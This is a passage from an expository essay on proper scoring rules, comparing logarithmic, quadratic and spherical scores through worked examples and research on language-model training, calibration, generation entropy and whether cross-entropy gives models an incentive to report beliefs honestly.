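McCutcheon replies by returning to additivity. Suppose two events are independent, and the first has probability 1/4 and the second 1/2. Paul gives the first event 1/2, and Quinn gives the second 1/4. By neutrality, their mistakes are equally bad. Now each also forecasts the other event, gives it the correct probability, and correctly treats the two events as independent. Neither has made a new mistake, so McCutcheon thinks neither forecaster's extra loss should increase, and certainly the two extra losses should not change by different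 amounts.

| Expected extra loss | Paul | Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, one event | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Quadratic, both events as one outcome | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| Logarithmic, one event | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Logarithmic, both events as one outcome | 0.131 | 0.144 |

The quadratic score gives their mistakes the same extra loss when we score one event, but different extra losses when we score both together. With the logarithmic score, the extra losses always differ, but the second forecast doesn't change them. A client therefore has to choose between treating the two mistakes equally and keeping the extra loss independent of correct forecasts about unrelated events.

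The f-divergences compare two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. They include total variation distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A correct forecast of an unrelated event multiplies both probabilities in a ratio by the same number, so it can't change any f-divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that is also the extra loss of a proper score. A score that rewards honesty and measures mistakes by an f-divergence must therefore be logarithmic.

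Neutrality is less selective. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it holds for a large family called kernel scores, which includes the continuous ranked probability score, so Selten needed his other axioms to arrive at the quadratic score.

### The most demanding score

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares scores without assuming a true distribution. An algorithm predicts each outcome in a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes from the ones before it. Vovk compares its total loss with that of an ideal strategy that can compute for an infinite time. The algorithm is optimal for a sequence if its total loss exceeds the ideal strategy's by at most some fixed amount, however long the sequence runs.

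Vovk proves that an algorithm that is optimal for a sequence under the logarithmic score is also optimal for it under every computable proper mixable loss. A loss is computable if a program can calculate it. Mixability concerns how much extra loss we incur when we merge several forecasters into one.

Suppose we average two forecasters' probabilities at every step, weighting each forecaster by the probability they gave to the outcomes so far. The merged forecaster gives the whole sequence the average of the two forecasters' probabilities for it, which is at least half of the higher one. Its total logarithmic loss is therefore at most log 2 more than the better forecaster's, however long the sequence is. With N forecasters, the limit is log N. A loss is mixable if some way of merging forecasters keeps the excess below a fixed multiple of log N.

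The formal definition is geometric. For each prediction p, plot the point

(e^(−η × charge if no), e^(−η × charge if yes))

and include every point below it and to its left, down to the axes. The loss is mixable if, for some positive η, the whole region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For the logarithmic score with η = 1, the plotted points are (1 − p, p). They lie on a straight line, so the region is a triangle. The quadratic and spherical scores are mixable too. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not, because its points lie on a curve that bends inwards whatever η is. Vovk needs mixability because it guarantees that there is an ideal strategy to compare with.

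The converse of the theorem is false for the quadratic and spherical scores. Suppose it never rains in a desert town, and a forecaster uses the learner's rule from the coin tosses. The forecast probabilities of rain are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the penalty for forecasting p on a dry day is p², the total penalty is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 0.645. The best possible total is 0, from always forecasting 0, so the learner stays within a fixed distance of the best total and is optimal for this sequence.

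The learner's total logarithmic loss after n dry days is log(n + 1), which is 6.9 after a thousand days and 13.8 after a million. It grows without limit, so the learner is not optimal under the logarithmic score. Vovk's example uses forecasts that approach zero more slowly, but the reasoning is the same. On a dry day, a small forecast p of rain adds about p to the logarithmic loss but only p² to the quadratic loss, so an infinite series of small mistakes can have an infinite total logarithmic loss and a finite total quadratic loss.

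Vovk gives a simple test for whether a smooth loss can replace the logarithmic score in the theorem. The rate at which the loss for a "no" rises with p, multiplied by 1 − p, must stay above some positive number. For the logarithmic score, this product is 1 everywhere. The quadratic score fails the test because its product is 2p(1 − p), which falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The difference therefore disappears if predictions can't be close to 0 or 1. If all predictions, including those of the ideal strategy, must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, then the same algorithms are optimal under every smooth, computable, proper and mixable loss. Machine learning researchers often impose such limits in experiments.

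Vovk concludes that people should prefer the logarithmic score because it is the most selective. But a stricter test is better only if the algorithms it rejects are worse in a way that matters. A farmer in the desert town would do the same thing whether the forecast was 1% or 0.01%, whereas an insurer who sells thousands of policies against rain would want to know which it is. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences and can't be used to compare two suboptimal algorithms, which is what people usually need to do.

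### Scoring a whole text

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the text that occurred, which is the product of 100 next-token probabilities. The quadratic score of the whole text also requires summing the squared probabilities of all the other texts. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) therefore say that the logarithmic score is usable on natural text because of this property, called locality.

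McCutcheon makes the same point about a knockout tournament with 64 players, which could unfold in 2⁶³ ways, or about nine quintillion. A forecaster who gives a probability for each of the 63 matches, once its players are known, has supplied everything the logarithmic score requires.

This argument is weaker than the size of the numbers suggests, because one can also apply the quadratic score to each token separately. The softmax has already calculated all 50,257 probabilities for the next token, so adding up their squares takes little extra computation. The sum of the per-token scores is still strictly proper for the next-token predictions. Shao and colleagues trained language models with the quadratic and spherical scores, using their own method, so the alternatives are feasible.

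When tokens are scored separately with a rule other than the logarithm, the total depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose one tokenizer splits "teapot" into "tea" and "pot", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Another tokenizer has a single token for "teapot", to which a second model gives 0.2. Both models give the word a probability of 0.2, so both have a total logarithmic loss of 1.609. If the loss for each token is (1 − p)² instead, the total is 0.61 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. Developers who train one model with one tokenizer can ignore this difference, but it would matter to anyone comparing the two models.

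### Penalties without limit

The logarithm makes the score additive but also unbounded. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that the logarithmic score was unique, but thought it impossible to use in practice because nobody can give a student a score of minus infinity. Vovk reports that infinite average losses on large test sets are an important reason for the popularity of the quadratic score.

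McCutcheon finds the penalty reasonable because forecasters who really gave an event no chance would bet any amount against it, and would keep betting after each loss. The penalty is infinite only for a probability of exactly zero. Someone who gave one in a trillion to the outcome that occurred loses just about 40 bits, or 28 nats. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, unless the computer rounds a very small one down to zero.

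Selten's second complaint applies even when no probability is zero. He calls a score hypersensitive if forecasting one distribution when another is true can have an enormous expected extra loss even though the two are arbitrarily close. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001 and a forecaster gives it e^(−10,000). The two probabilities differ by only 0.001, but the forecaster's expected extra loss is about 10 under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.000002 under the quadratic score. Selten argued that people rarely have good theoretical reasons to choose a probability of 10⁻⁵ over one of 10⁻¹⁰, yet that choice can decide which of two theories scores better under the logarithmic score.

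McCutcheon replies that the problem rarely arises with sensible forecasts. Suppose a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge, and a forecaster puts the chance at 10⁻¹⁰. The expected extra loss is only about 0.0001 per toss, because the event is rare. If the forecaster says 10⁻⁵⁰ instead, the expected extra loss is still about 0.001. In a large tournament, every complete set of results is very improbable, but forecasters can reach a sensible figure by multiplying the probabilities of individual matches.

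That reply is about averages, while Selten was worried about single comparisons. If the coin does land on its edge, a forecaster who gave that outcome probability 10⁻¹⁰ has a loss 11.5 higher than one who gave it 10⁻⁵. Someone who gives heads 60% when the coin is fair has an expected extra loss of about 0.02 per toss, so that error would take about 560 tosses to add as much loss as the single edge landing.

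## How the choice of scoring rule matters when a model is imperfect

Under every strictly proper score, the true distribution is the best prediction. Real models fall short of it because their family does not contain it, data are limited, or training ends too soon. The scores often rank imperfect predictions differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore has some influence over which errors a model makes.

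### One wrong model, fitted twice

Suppose a commuter takes two trains a day. On 60% of days neither train is late, on 10% exactly one is, and on 30% both are, because bad weather usually delays both. An analyst uses the same model as for the pairs of coin tosses, a binomial with two trials, so each train is late with probability θ, independently of the other. The three outcomes then have the probabilities

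(1 − θ)², 2θ(1 − θ) and θ²

No single θ can match both the 30% and the 60%, because the first requires θ to be 0.55 and the second requires it to be 0.23.

The expected log loss is

−1.3 log(1 − θ) − 0.7 log θ − 0.1 log 2

and it is lowest at θ = 0.35. The expected quadratic score is

0.8 − 2θ + 8.6θ² − 12θ³ + 6θ⁴

and it is lowest at θ = 0.17.

| | None late | One late | Both late | Expected log loss | Expected quadratic score |
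|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.898 | 0.540 |
| Log fit, θ = 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 1.226 | 0.729 |
| Quadratic fit, θ = 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 1.413 | 0.655 |

Both fits use the exact frequencies and find the exact minimum, so they differ only because of the scoring rule, not because of sampling error.

Which fit is better depends on its use. A railway that pays a refund for every late train should use the log fit, which gives the correct average of 0.7 late trains a day, while the quadratic fit gives only 0.34. A traveller who wants the chance of a day without delays should use the quadratic fit, which gives 69%, closer to the true 60% than the log fit's 42%. The log fit also makes one late train the most likely outcome, although it is the least common. But the quadratic fit would badly mislead a traveller worried about two late trains in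 a day, because it gives a 3% chance to an outcome that occurs on 30% of days.

### Scores as sums over decisions

A forecast matters to people when it changes what they do. Suppose a traveller leaves home early whenever the forecast probability that both trains will be late is above some threshold c. This is the right policy if leaving early unnecessarily incurs a loss of c and being caught by a double delay incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) for leaving early and (1 − c)q for leaving at the usual time. The first is smaller exactly when q is above c.

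Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that one can build proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes by adding up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight ω(c) for each. Essentially every such score has this form, a result they trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, to Savage, and in its most general version to a 1989 paper by Schervish. If the forecast is p and the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted for nothing. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act. The charges are therefore

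charge if no = ∫ c ω(c) dc, from 0 to p

charge if yes = ∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, from p to 1

Equal weight on every threshold, ω(c) = 1, gives penalties of p²/2 and (1 − p)²/2, which is the quadratic score apart from its scale. The weight ω(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)] gives −log(1 − p) and −log p, the logarithmic score. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 11 at 10%, 101 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, and it rises in the same way towards 100%.

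A wrong forecast harms only people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability, because everyone else acts as they would if they knew the true probability. The quadratic fit gives the double delay a probability of 3% when the true probability is 30%, so it harms travellers with thresholds between 3% and 30%. Travellers with thresholds below 10% account for 46% of the extra quadratic loss from this mistake and 68% of the extra log loss.

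The weights apply to yes-or-no questions, and both scores for the trains are sums over such questions. The quadratic score is the sum of the squared errors on "none late", "one late" and "both late". The logarithmic score is the log loss for "both late" plus, on days when that does not happen, the log loss for "one late". This table splits each fit's expected extra loss into these terms.

| | Log fit, θ = 0.35 | Quadratic fit, θ = 0.17 |
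|---|---|---|
| Log loss, both late? | 0.1105 | 0.4728 |
| Log loss, if not both, one late? | 0.2171 | 0.0425 |
| **Extra log loss** | 0.3276 | 0.5153 |
| Quadratic, none late? | 0.0315 | 0.0079 |
| Quadratic, one late? | 0.1260 | 0.0332 |
| Quadratic, both late? | 0.0315 | 0.0735 |
| **Extra quadratic loss** | 0.1890 | 0.1146 |

Raising θ from 0.17 to 0.35 improves the forecast of a double delay and makes the other forecasts worse. Under the logarithmic score, the improvement reduces the loss by 0.362 and the worse forecasts increase it by 0.175, so the change is worthwhile. Under the quadratic score, the reduction is 0.042 and the increase is 0.116, so it is not. The logarithmic score gives so much weight to the double delay because the quadratic fit gives it a probability of 3%, where 1/[c(1 − c)] is large.

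If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, then every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes ranks that forecaster at least as high. The choice of score matters only when each forecaster is better at some thresholds. Suppose an event has a probability of 30%, and one forecaster gives it 10% and another 50%. The quadratic score penalizes both errors equally, but the expected extra log loss is 0.154 for the 10% forecast and 0.082 for the 50% forecast.

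Buja and colleagues regard the heavy weights of the logarithmic score as a weakness when a model is too rigid. Trying to do well at very high and very low thresholds at once can leave it doing badly at both. They suggest choosing weights to suit the decision, and offer a family for the purpose,

ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

where α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score and α = β = 1 the quadratic. A doctor who treats patients above a 20% risk could pick α and β so that most of the weight lies around 20%. They expect this to help rigid models, such as those with a linear formula, more than flexible ones, which can come closer to the truth at every threshold.

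Someone who fits a model without knowing who will use it, as language model developers usually do, has no such threshold to aim for. Weighting all thresholds equally is not neutral either, because it treats the difference between 1% and 2% as no more important than the difference between 50% and 51%.

### Language models trained with other scores

Shao and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered a good deal when training language models, although one might expect it to matter little because neural networks are flexible. They trained the models with the quadratic and spherical scores, leaving all other settings as they were for the logarithmic score. The choice mattered partly for reasons unrelated to thresholds.

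They first trained models from scratch to translate English into German and French and to summarise news articles. Models trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three tasks, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the quadratic. They suggest this happened because the settings came from earlier work that used the logarithmic score, and because that score gives a stronger signal early in training.

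If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, slightly raising the correct token's logit lowers the log loss at a rate of almost 1, but the quadratic score at a rate of only about 0.00006. Many optimisers enlarge steps that are small everywhere, which would correct much of this difference at the start. Later in training, though, correct tokens that the model gives very low probability still contribute little to the quadratic gradient compared with other tokens, so the model learns slowly from its worst mistakes.

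The results were different when they began with the logarithmic score and switched to another for the last part of training, with the same total number of steps. They also tried the new scores on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, language models that Meta released in 2023. They changed only the loss for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good responses, and used 52,000 examples. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many short runs of words a translation or summary shares with one written by a person. Higher values are better.

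| Task and measure | Logarithmic throughout | Quadratic at the end | Spherical at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| English to French, BLEU | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation tasks, BLEU | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, average of four translation tasks, BLEU | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
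| LLaMA-7B, news summaries, ROUGE-1 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 30.9 |

The switch helped in every row, and it helped LLaMA-7B the most. On a test of open-ended questions, the models tuned with the quadratic and spherical scores did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, while the model tuned with the logarithmic score was better at writing and role play.

These gains do not show that the probabilities improved, because BLEU and ROUGE score only one finished text, which the program found by searching for a highly probable output. They don't take into account the probabilities of any other text. When Shao and colleagues followed an English-to-German model through the switch, its quadratic and spherical scores improved slightly and its BLEU score rose, but its log loss became much worse. The model was producing better translations while giving less probability to the ones people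 had written. That may be acceptable to developers who only need a good translation, but it would be a problem for anyone who uses the probabilities.

The gains also depended on whether the original model was trained with label smoothing, a common precaution against overconfidence. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, 100% on the correct token, with one that spreads a little probability over all the others. On translation between English and ten other languages, switching to the quadratic score raised the average BLEU of models trained without smoothing from 32.8 to 33.4, and switching to the spherical score raised it to 33.8. Models trained with smoothing started at 33.9 and did not improve with either score.

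The reason is how the scores treat very small probabilities. With 100 tokens, a smoothed target might give 90.1% to the correct token and 0.1% to each of the others. A model that ignores the smoothing and gives 100% to the correct token has an infinite expected log loss, but its expected quadratic loss is only 0.0099 above the minimum, and its expected spherical loss only about 0.0001 above. All three scores are strictly proper for the smoothed target, but matching that target barely lowers the spherical loss. Shao and colleagues addressed this by adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probabilities were too low. BLEU then rose to 34.5 with the quadratic score and 34.4 with the spherical. Their best results on this task therefore came from combining another score with a logarithmic term for the small probabilities.

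### Five rewards for one forecaster

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast events and then scoring its probabilities. The researchers used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing, all from news between July 2024 and January 2026. One type of question was whether a given candidate would win the Portuguese presidential election. For each question, the model received only news from before a cutoff date and had to reason in words before giving a probability.

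Here the model states its probability as part of its answer, so the training method was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of eight answers to each question, and a scoring rule rewarded each answer based on its stated probability and the actual outcome. Training then made answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Many versions of this method also divide the rewards by their spread within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it would scale rewards differently in each group and could distort the incentive that a proper score provides.

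They trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper score: the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores, and two from Buja's family. Of those two, Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with an average of around 20%, and Beta(8,8) puts about 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%.

The scoring rules differ in how much they separate the scores of two predictions. Suppose an event happens. Under the logarithmic score, the gap between the scores for predictions of 2% and 10% is about nine times as large as the gap for predictions of 40% and 48%. Under the quadratic score, it is less than twice as large.

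In the table, the quadratic score is (1 − p)² if the event happened and p² if it did not, which is half the size of Brier's original. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. The ranking measure is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

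| Training reward | Log loss | Quadratic score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
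| No training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every question a probability of 27%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the training set, would have had a quadratic score of about 0.204. All five trained models did better than the untrained model. The model trained with the logarithmic reward had the best log loss, and the one trained with the quadratic reward had the best quadratic score, as expected from the theory of imperfect models.

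Turtel and colleagues also scored every model by every rule. The other three models, trained with the spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) rules, did not fit the pattern, since none was the best under its own score. The Beta(8,8) model was the worst of the five trained models under Beta(8,8), at 0.1113 against 0.1078 for the quadratic model. If each model had reached the lowest loss available to it, no other model could have scored better under that model's own rule on the training distribution. The reward seems to have affected how well the training worked more than which imperfect optimum it reached.

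Much of the ranking may also be due to chance. The main comparison used one training run for each reward, and the quadratic scores of the models trained with the logarithmic and quadratic rewards differ by only 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rewards, the quadratic scores of the three trained with the quadratic reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682.

| Average of three runs | Log loss | Quadratic score | Calibration error | Ranking |
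|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic reward | 0.5126 | 0.1651 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Quadratic reward | 0.5242 | 0.1662 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

On average, the models trained with the logarithmic reward now had the better quadratic score too. Their advantage in log loss is more convincing, because all three had a lower log loss than any model trained with the quadratic reward. The ranking also depends on how answers are combined. When the forecast was the median of five answers to each question, the quadratic model from the main comparison had both the best log loss and the best quadratic score.

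The kinds of error the models made did differ consistently across runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into systematic bias, random scatter and lack of relevant information. The logarithmic models had less bias and scatter, while the quadratic models made more use of relevant information. Averaging several answers reduces scatter but cannot add information, so someone who plans to average might prefer the quadratic models despite their slightly worse scores.

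The experiment is a weak test of what is special about the logarithm. Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log loss could never exceed 6.9 and very low probabilities were less risky than usual. The models' answers also differed more than sevenfold in average length, so the models used unequal amounts of computation. All five rewards used the same training settings, which may suit some rewards better than others. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. This makes the data harder for others to reproduce, though it is no reason to think that the comparison favours any particular score.

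### When low log loss brings calibration

The logarithmic reward gave better calibration in most of these runs, but minimising log loss does not guarantee calibration in general, although people often assume it does. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it minimises log loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a further condition is needed, and work out what it is.

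Their counterexample has one input, x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the half of cases that are "no" and between −1 and 3 for the half that are "yes". The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the one with the lowest log loss is about 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). When this model gives "yes" a probability of 75%, the answer is "yes" half the time, and when it gives 90%, the answer is always "yes".

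| Prediction | Expected log loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.347 | Yes |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | No |
| 50% for every case | 0.693 | Yes |

The logistic family includes the constant prediction, which is a curve with zero slope and is perfectly calibrated. Minimising log loss selects a different curve, because separating likelier cases from less likely ones lowers the loss by more than the resulting miscalibration raises it. So one model can have a much lower log loss than another and still be worse calibrated.

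Under any strictly proper score, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing its predicted probabilities with others would lower its expected loss. Suppose it rains on 60% of the days when a model gives a 70% chance of rain. Replacing every 70% with 60% would lower the average log loss on those days by 0.023, without any new information about the weather. If it rained on 70% of those days instead, replacing 70% with any other value would raise the expected loss, because log loss is strictly proper. The same reasoning applies to every probability that the model gives.

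The condition requires only that relabelling cannot reduce the loss, so a model can meet it without being close to the truth. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and gives each group one probability, can meet it easily, because changing a group's probability still gives a decision tree. Meeting it is harder for logistic regression, because the adjusted curve is usually no longer logistic. The binomial model of the trains has the same problem. It gives a probability of 46% to "one late", which happens on 10% of days, and no θ corrects that without making other forecasts worse.

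No network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gentle adjustments to the raw number behind each prediction, which may move it by at most 4 and by amounts that change gradually. They measure calibration error by multiplying each outcome minus its forecast by a weight, averaging the results, and choosing the weights that make the average largest. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and change gradually with the forecast. If no gentle adjustment can lower the expected log loss by more than δ, then

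calibration error ≤ √(δ/2)

For example, if the best adjustment would lower the loss by 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1, and if it would lower the loss by 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01. So if a model is badly miscalibrated, some adjustment will always lower its loss noticeably. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, gentle adjustments can provably lower its loss only a little.

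This may explain why many large networks are calibrated without being trained for it. A few extra layers can make a gentle adjustment, so a deep network can probably learn one during ordinary training. If such an adjustment would reduce the loss, gradient descent would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues describe this last step as informal and speculative.

Image classifiers of the mid-2010s were often badly calibrated, although they too were trained to minimise cross-entropy. They were trained on small data sets until they fitted them almost perfectly, so their loss could be close to zero on the training images but not on new ones. Adjusting the probabilities would have lowered the loss on new images but not on the training images, so training did not make that adjustment. Large language models are often trained on each piece of text only once, so their training loss is close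 to their loss on new text.

The theorem covers yes-or-no labels. For next-token prediction, a single adjustment already gives a useful condition. Temperature is a number by which a program divides all the raw numbers before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens, and one above 1 spreads it out. Dividing by a temperature of 1/b raises each probability to the power b and rescales, so the loss becomes

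−b log p(y) + log Σ p(z)^b

The slope of this expression at b = 1 is −log p(y) + Σ p(z) log p(z), which is the model's loss minus the entropy of its prediction. If no change of temperature would lower the average loss, the average slope is zero. The model's average loss then equals the average entropy of its predictions, which is the loss we would expect if outcomes followed the predicted probabilities.

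The model that gave "tea", "coffee" and "milk" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fails this test. The entropy of its prediction is 0.802, but its expected loss is 1.122, so a higher temperature would reduce its loss. For the exact model, both are 1.030.

### Text that the model writes itself

That condition applies to predictions in contexts that people wrote, because teacher forcing scores the model only in those contexts. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier words, and the training loss has no term for those contexts unless people happened to write the same words. This difference matters unless the model matches human text exactly, because small errors accumulate. An extra loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical human text about 22,000 times less probable under the model than under the true distribution.

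Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured the effect in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* by comparing a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates, which is its average log loss on its own output. The two should be equal. A model whose entropy is higher than its log loss on human text tends to become incoherent, while one whose entropy is lower tends to repeat itself. They tested models from four open families, with about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 examples for up to 1,024 tokens.

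On human text, the models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. In text that the models generated, the entropy per token started close to the log loss and then kept rising. Models with low log loss had roughly the right uncertainty at the beginning, but they became too uncertain as more of the context consisted of their own output.

Larger models had lower log loss but drifted almost as much on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues use an exponent to describe how calibration error changes with scale. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold takes ten billion times as much data, assuming that the model grows in proportion. For Wikipedia and stories, the exponents were around 0 in the older model families and −0.13 in the newer ones. Larger models did improve on code, where the exponents were about −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones.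 All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do better still, given that the newer families improved on the older ones.

They explain this by the many rare things that prose contains. In a simplified version, a model that generates a token it saw only once in training cannot predict what comes next, and everything after that token is close to random. If the token ranked i in frequency has a probability proportional to 1/i^a, the chance of generating such a token after training on m tokens falls roughly as m^(1/a − 1). For prose, a is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because it always brings new rare tokens. For code, a is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. These predictions are close to their measurements, but three data sets are too few to confirm the theory.

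Users rarely notice the drift because the models they use have usually been adjusted. Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of generated text. Instruction tuning does too, and it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. Both adjustments raise the log loss on human text, as switching to the quadratic score did for Shao and colleagues' translation model. The adjusted models write more coherently, but their output is less varied because they give less probability to much of what people write.

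Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can, in principle, bring the entropy into line with the log loss without raising the loss, provided that another model can accurately predict how uncertain each continuation will be. The procedure lowers the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to very uncertain continuations. They do not consider it practical because it would require a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary.

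## Whether a model trained with cross-entropy has an incentive to be honest

A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes and dishonest if it doesn't, regardless of its accuracy. Language models train on a strictly proper score, and such scores reward honest reports, but this may not mean that training gives the models an incentive to be honest.

Shao and colleagues describe training in this way. They call a scoring rule strictly proper if it "encourages models to report their true beliefs or probabilities". Later in the same paper, they say the loss encourages the model to report the true distribution, which their equations define as the distribution of the data. But a belief is a different thing from the frequency of a word in a body of text. Written out in full, the argument for honesty is:

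1. The logarithmic score is strictly proper.
2. Training minimises this score.
3. The model's output distribution is its report.
4. The model has a belief, which the report may match or misstate.
5. The model acts to improve its score.

Therefore, training leads the model to report its belief honestly.

The first premise is a theorem. The second is roughly true of the two training stages that use cross-entropy, which are predicting web text and imitating good responses. However, gradient descent only lowers the loss on the training text and may not reach the minimum. The other three premises describe the network as if it were a paid forecaster.

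### What the output is a report of

The softmax gives probabilities for the next token. If a model gives "tea" a probability of 50% after "she poured a cup of", it is predicting how likely the writer was to put "tea" next, not how likely the cup was to contain tea.

Sometimes a prediction about text is also a prediction about the world. Exam questions on the web usually come with the correct answer, so the probability that a model gives to the letter B after a multiple-choice question can also serve as the probability that B is right. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on such questions in 2023. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recount in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

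Most users see only text sampled from these probabilities, and it can sound much more certain than the probabilities justify. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain every day could produce her forecasts the same way. Each morning she would roll a ten-sided die and, without mentioning the 30%, announce "it will rain" if it shows 1, 2 or 3, and "it will stay dry" otherwise. Even if her probabilities were perfect, she would be stating each forecast with a certainty she doesn't have.

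A language model with no information about a person's birthday may spread its probability evenly over the year, and the program then draws one date to print. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Cross-entropy training doesn't penalise such guesses directly, because under teacher forcing the program never draws a date. It only scores the probability the model gave to the date in the text.

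### Whether there is a belief to misstate

A client needs a proper scoring rule because a forecaster can report something other than what they believe. It is less clear what a neural network's belief would be, as distinct from its output.

The network's output distribution may simply be its belief. In that case the network can't misreport its belief, and no scoring rule could make it more honest. Suppose engineers trained a network with a loss equal to 1 minus the probability given to the word that occurred. The network would learn to give "tea" 100%, although tea follows the phrase only half the time. Training with a proper scoring rule would instead teach it to give the correct 50%, which on this view would make it more accurate but no more honest.

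The other, more promising possibility is that the belief is somewhere in the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which those numbers helped predict whether a model's answers were accurate. But the loss depends only on the probability the output gave to the token that occurred. Two networks with the same output in every training context have the same loss, whatever they represent internally, so the loss has no term that compares the output with a belief.

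Training does have one effect that resembles honest reporting: it tends to make a network use what it has learned, at least for predicting text. If a network's activations contain information that would improve its prediction of the next token, but its output ignores that information, a change to the later layers would lower the loss. Gradient descent would probably find that change, for the same reason that Błasiok and colleagues expect it to find gentle adjustments that improve calibration.

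The comparison with a forecaster also fails because a forecaster calculates the expected loss from their own belief, whereas gradient descent averages the loss over the text. Someone who wrongly believes that "coffee" has a 40% chance still expects to do best by reporting 40%. But suppose some layer of a network represented the probabilities of "tea", "coffee" and "milk" as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, when the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average loss would be 0.025 nats higher if the network output these internal probabilities than if it output the true frequencies. Training would therefore push the output away from the supposed belief and towards the frequencies in the text.

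### When the text repeats a falsehood

The difference matters most when people often write something untrue. Many people say the red of a matador's cape enrages the bull, but bulls can barely see red and charge at the cape's movement. Suppose the phrase "what makes the bull charge is the cape's" is followed in a large body of text by "colour" 80% of the time and "movement" 20% of the time.

| Prediction | "colour" | "movement" | Expected log loss |
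|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Almost certain of the truth | 1% | 99% | 3.69 |

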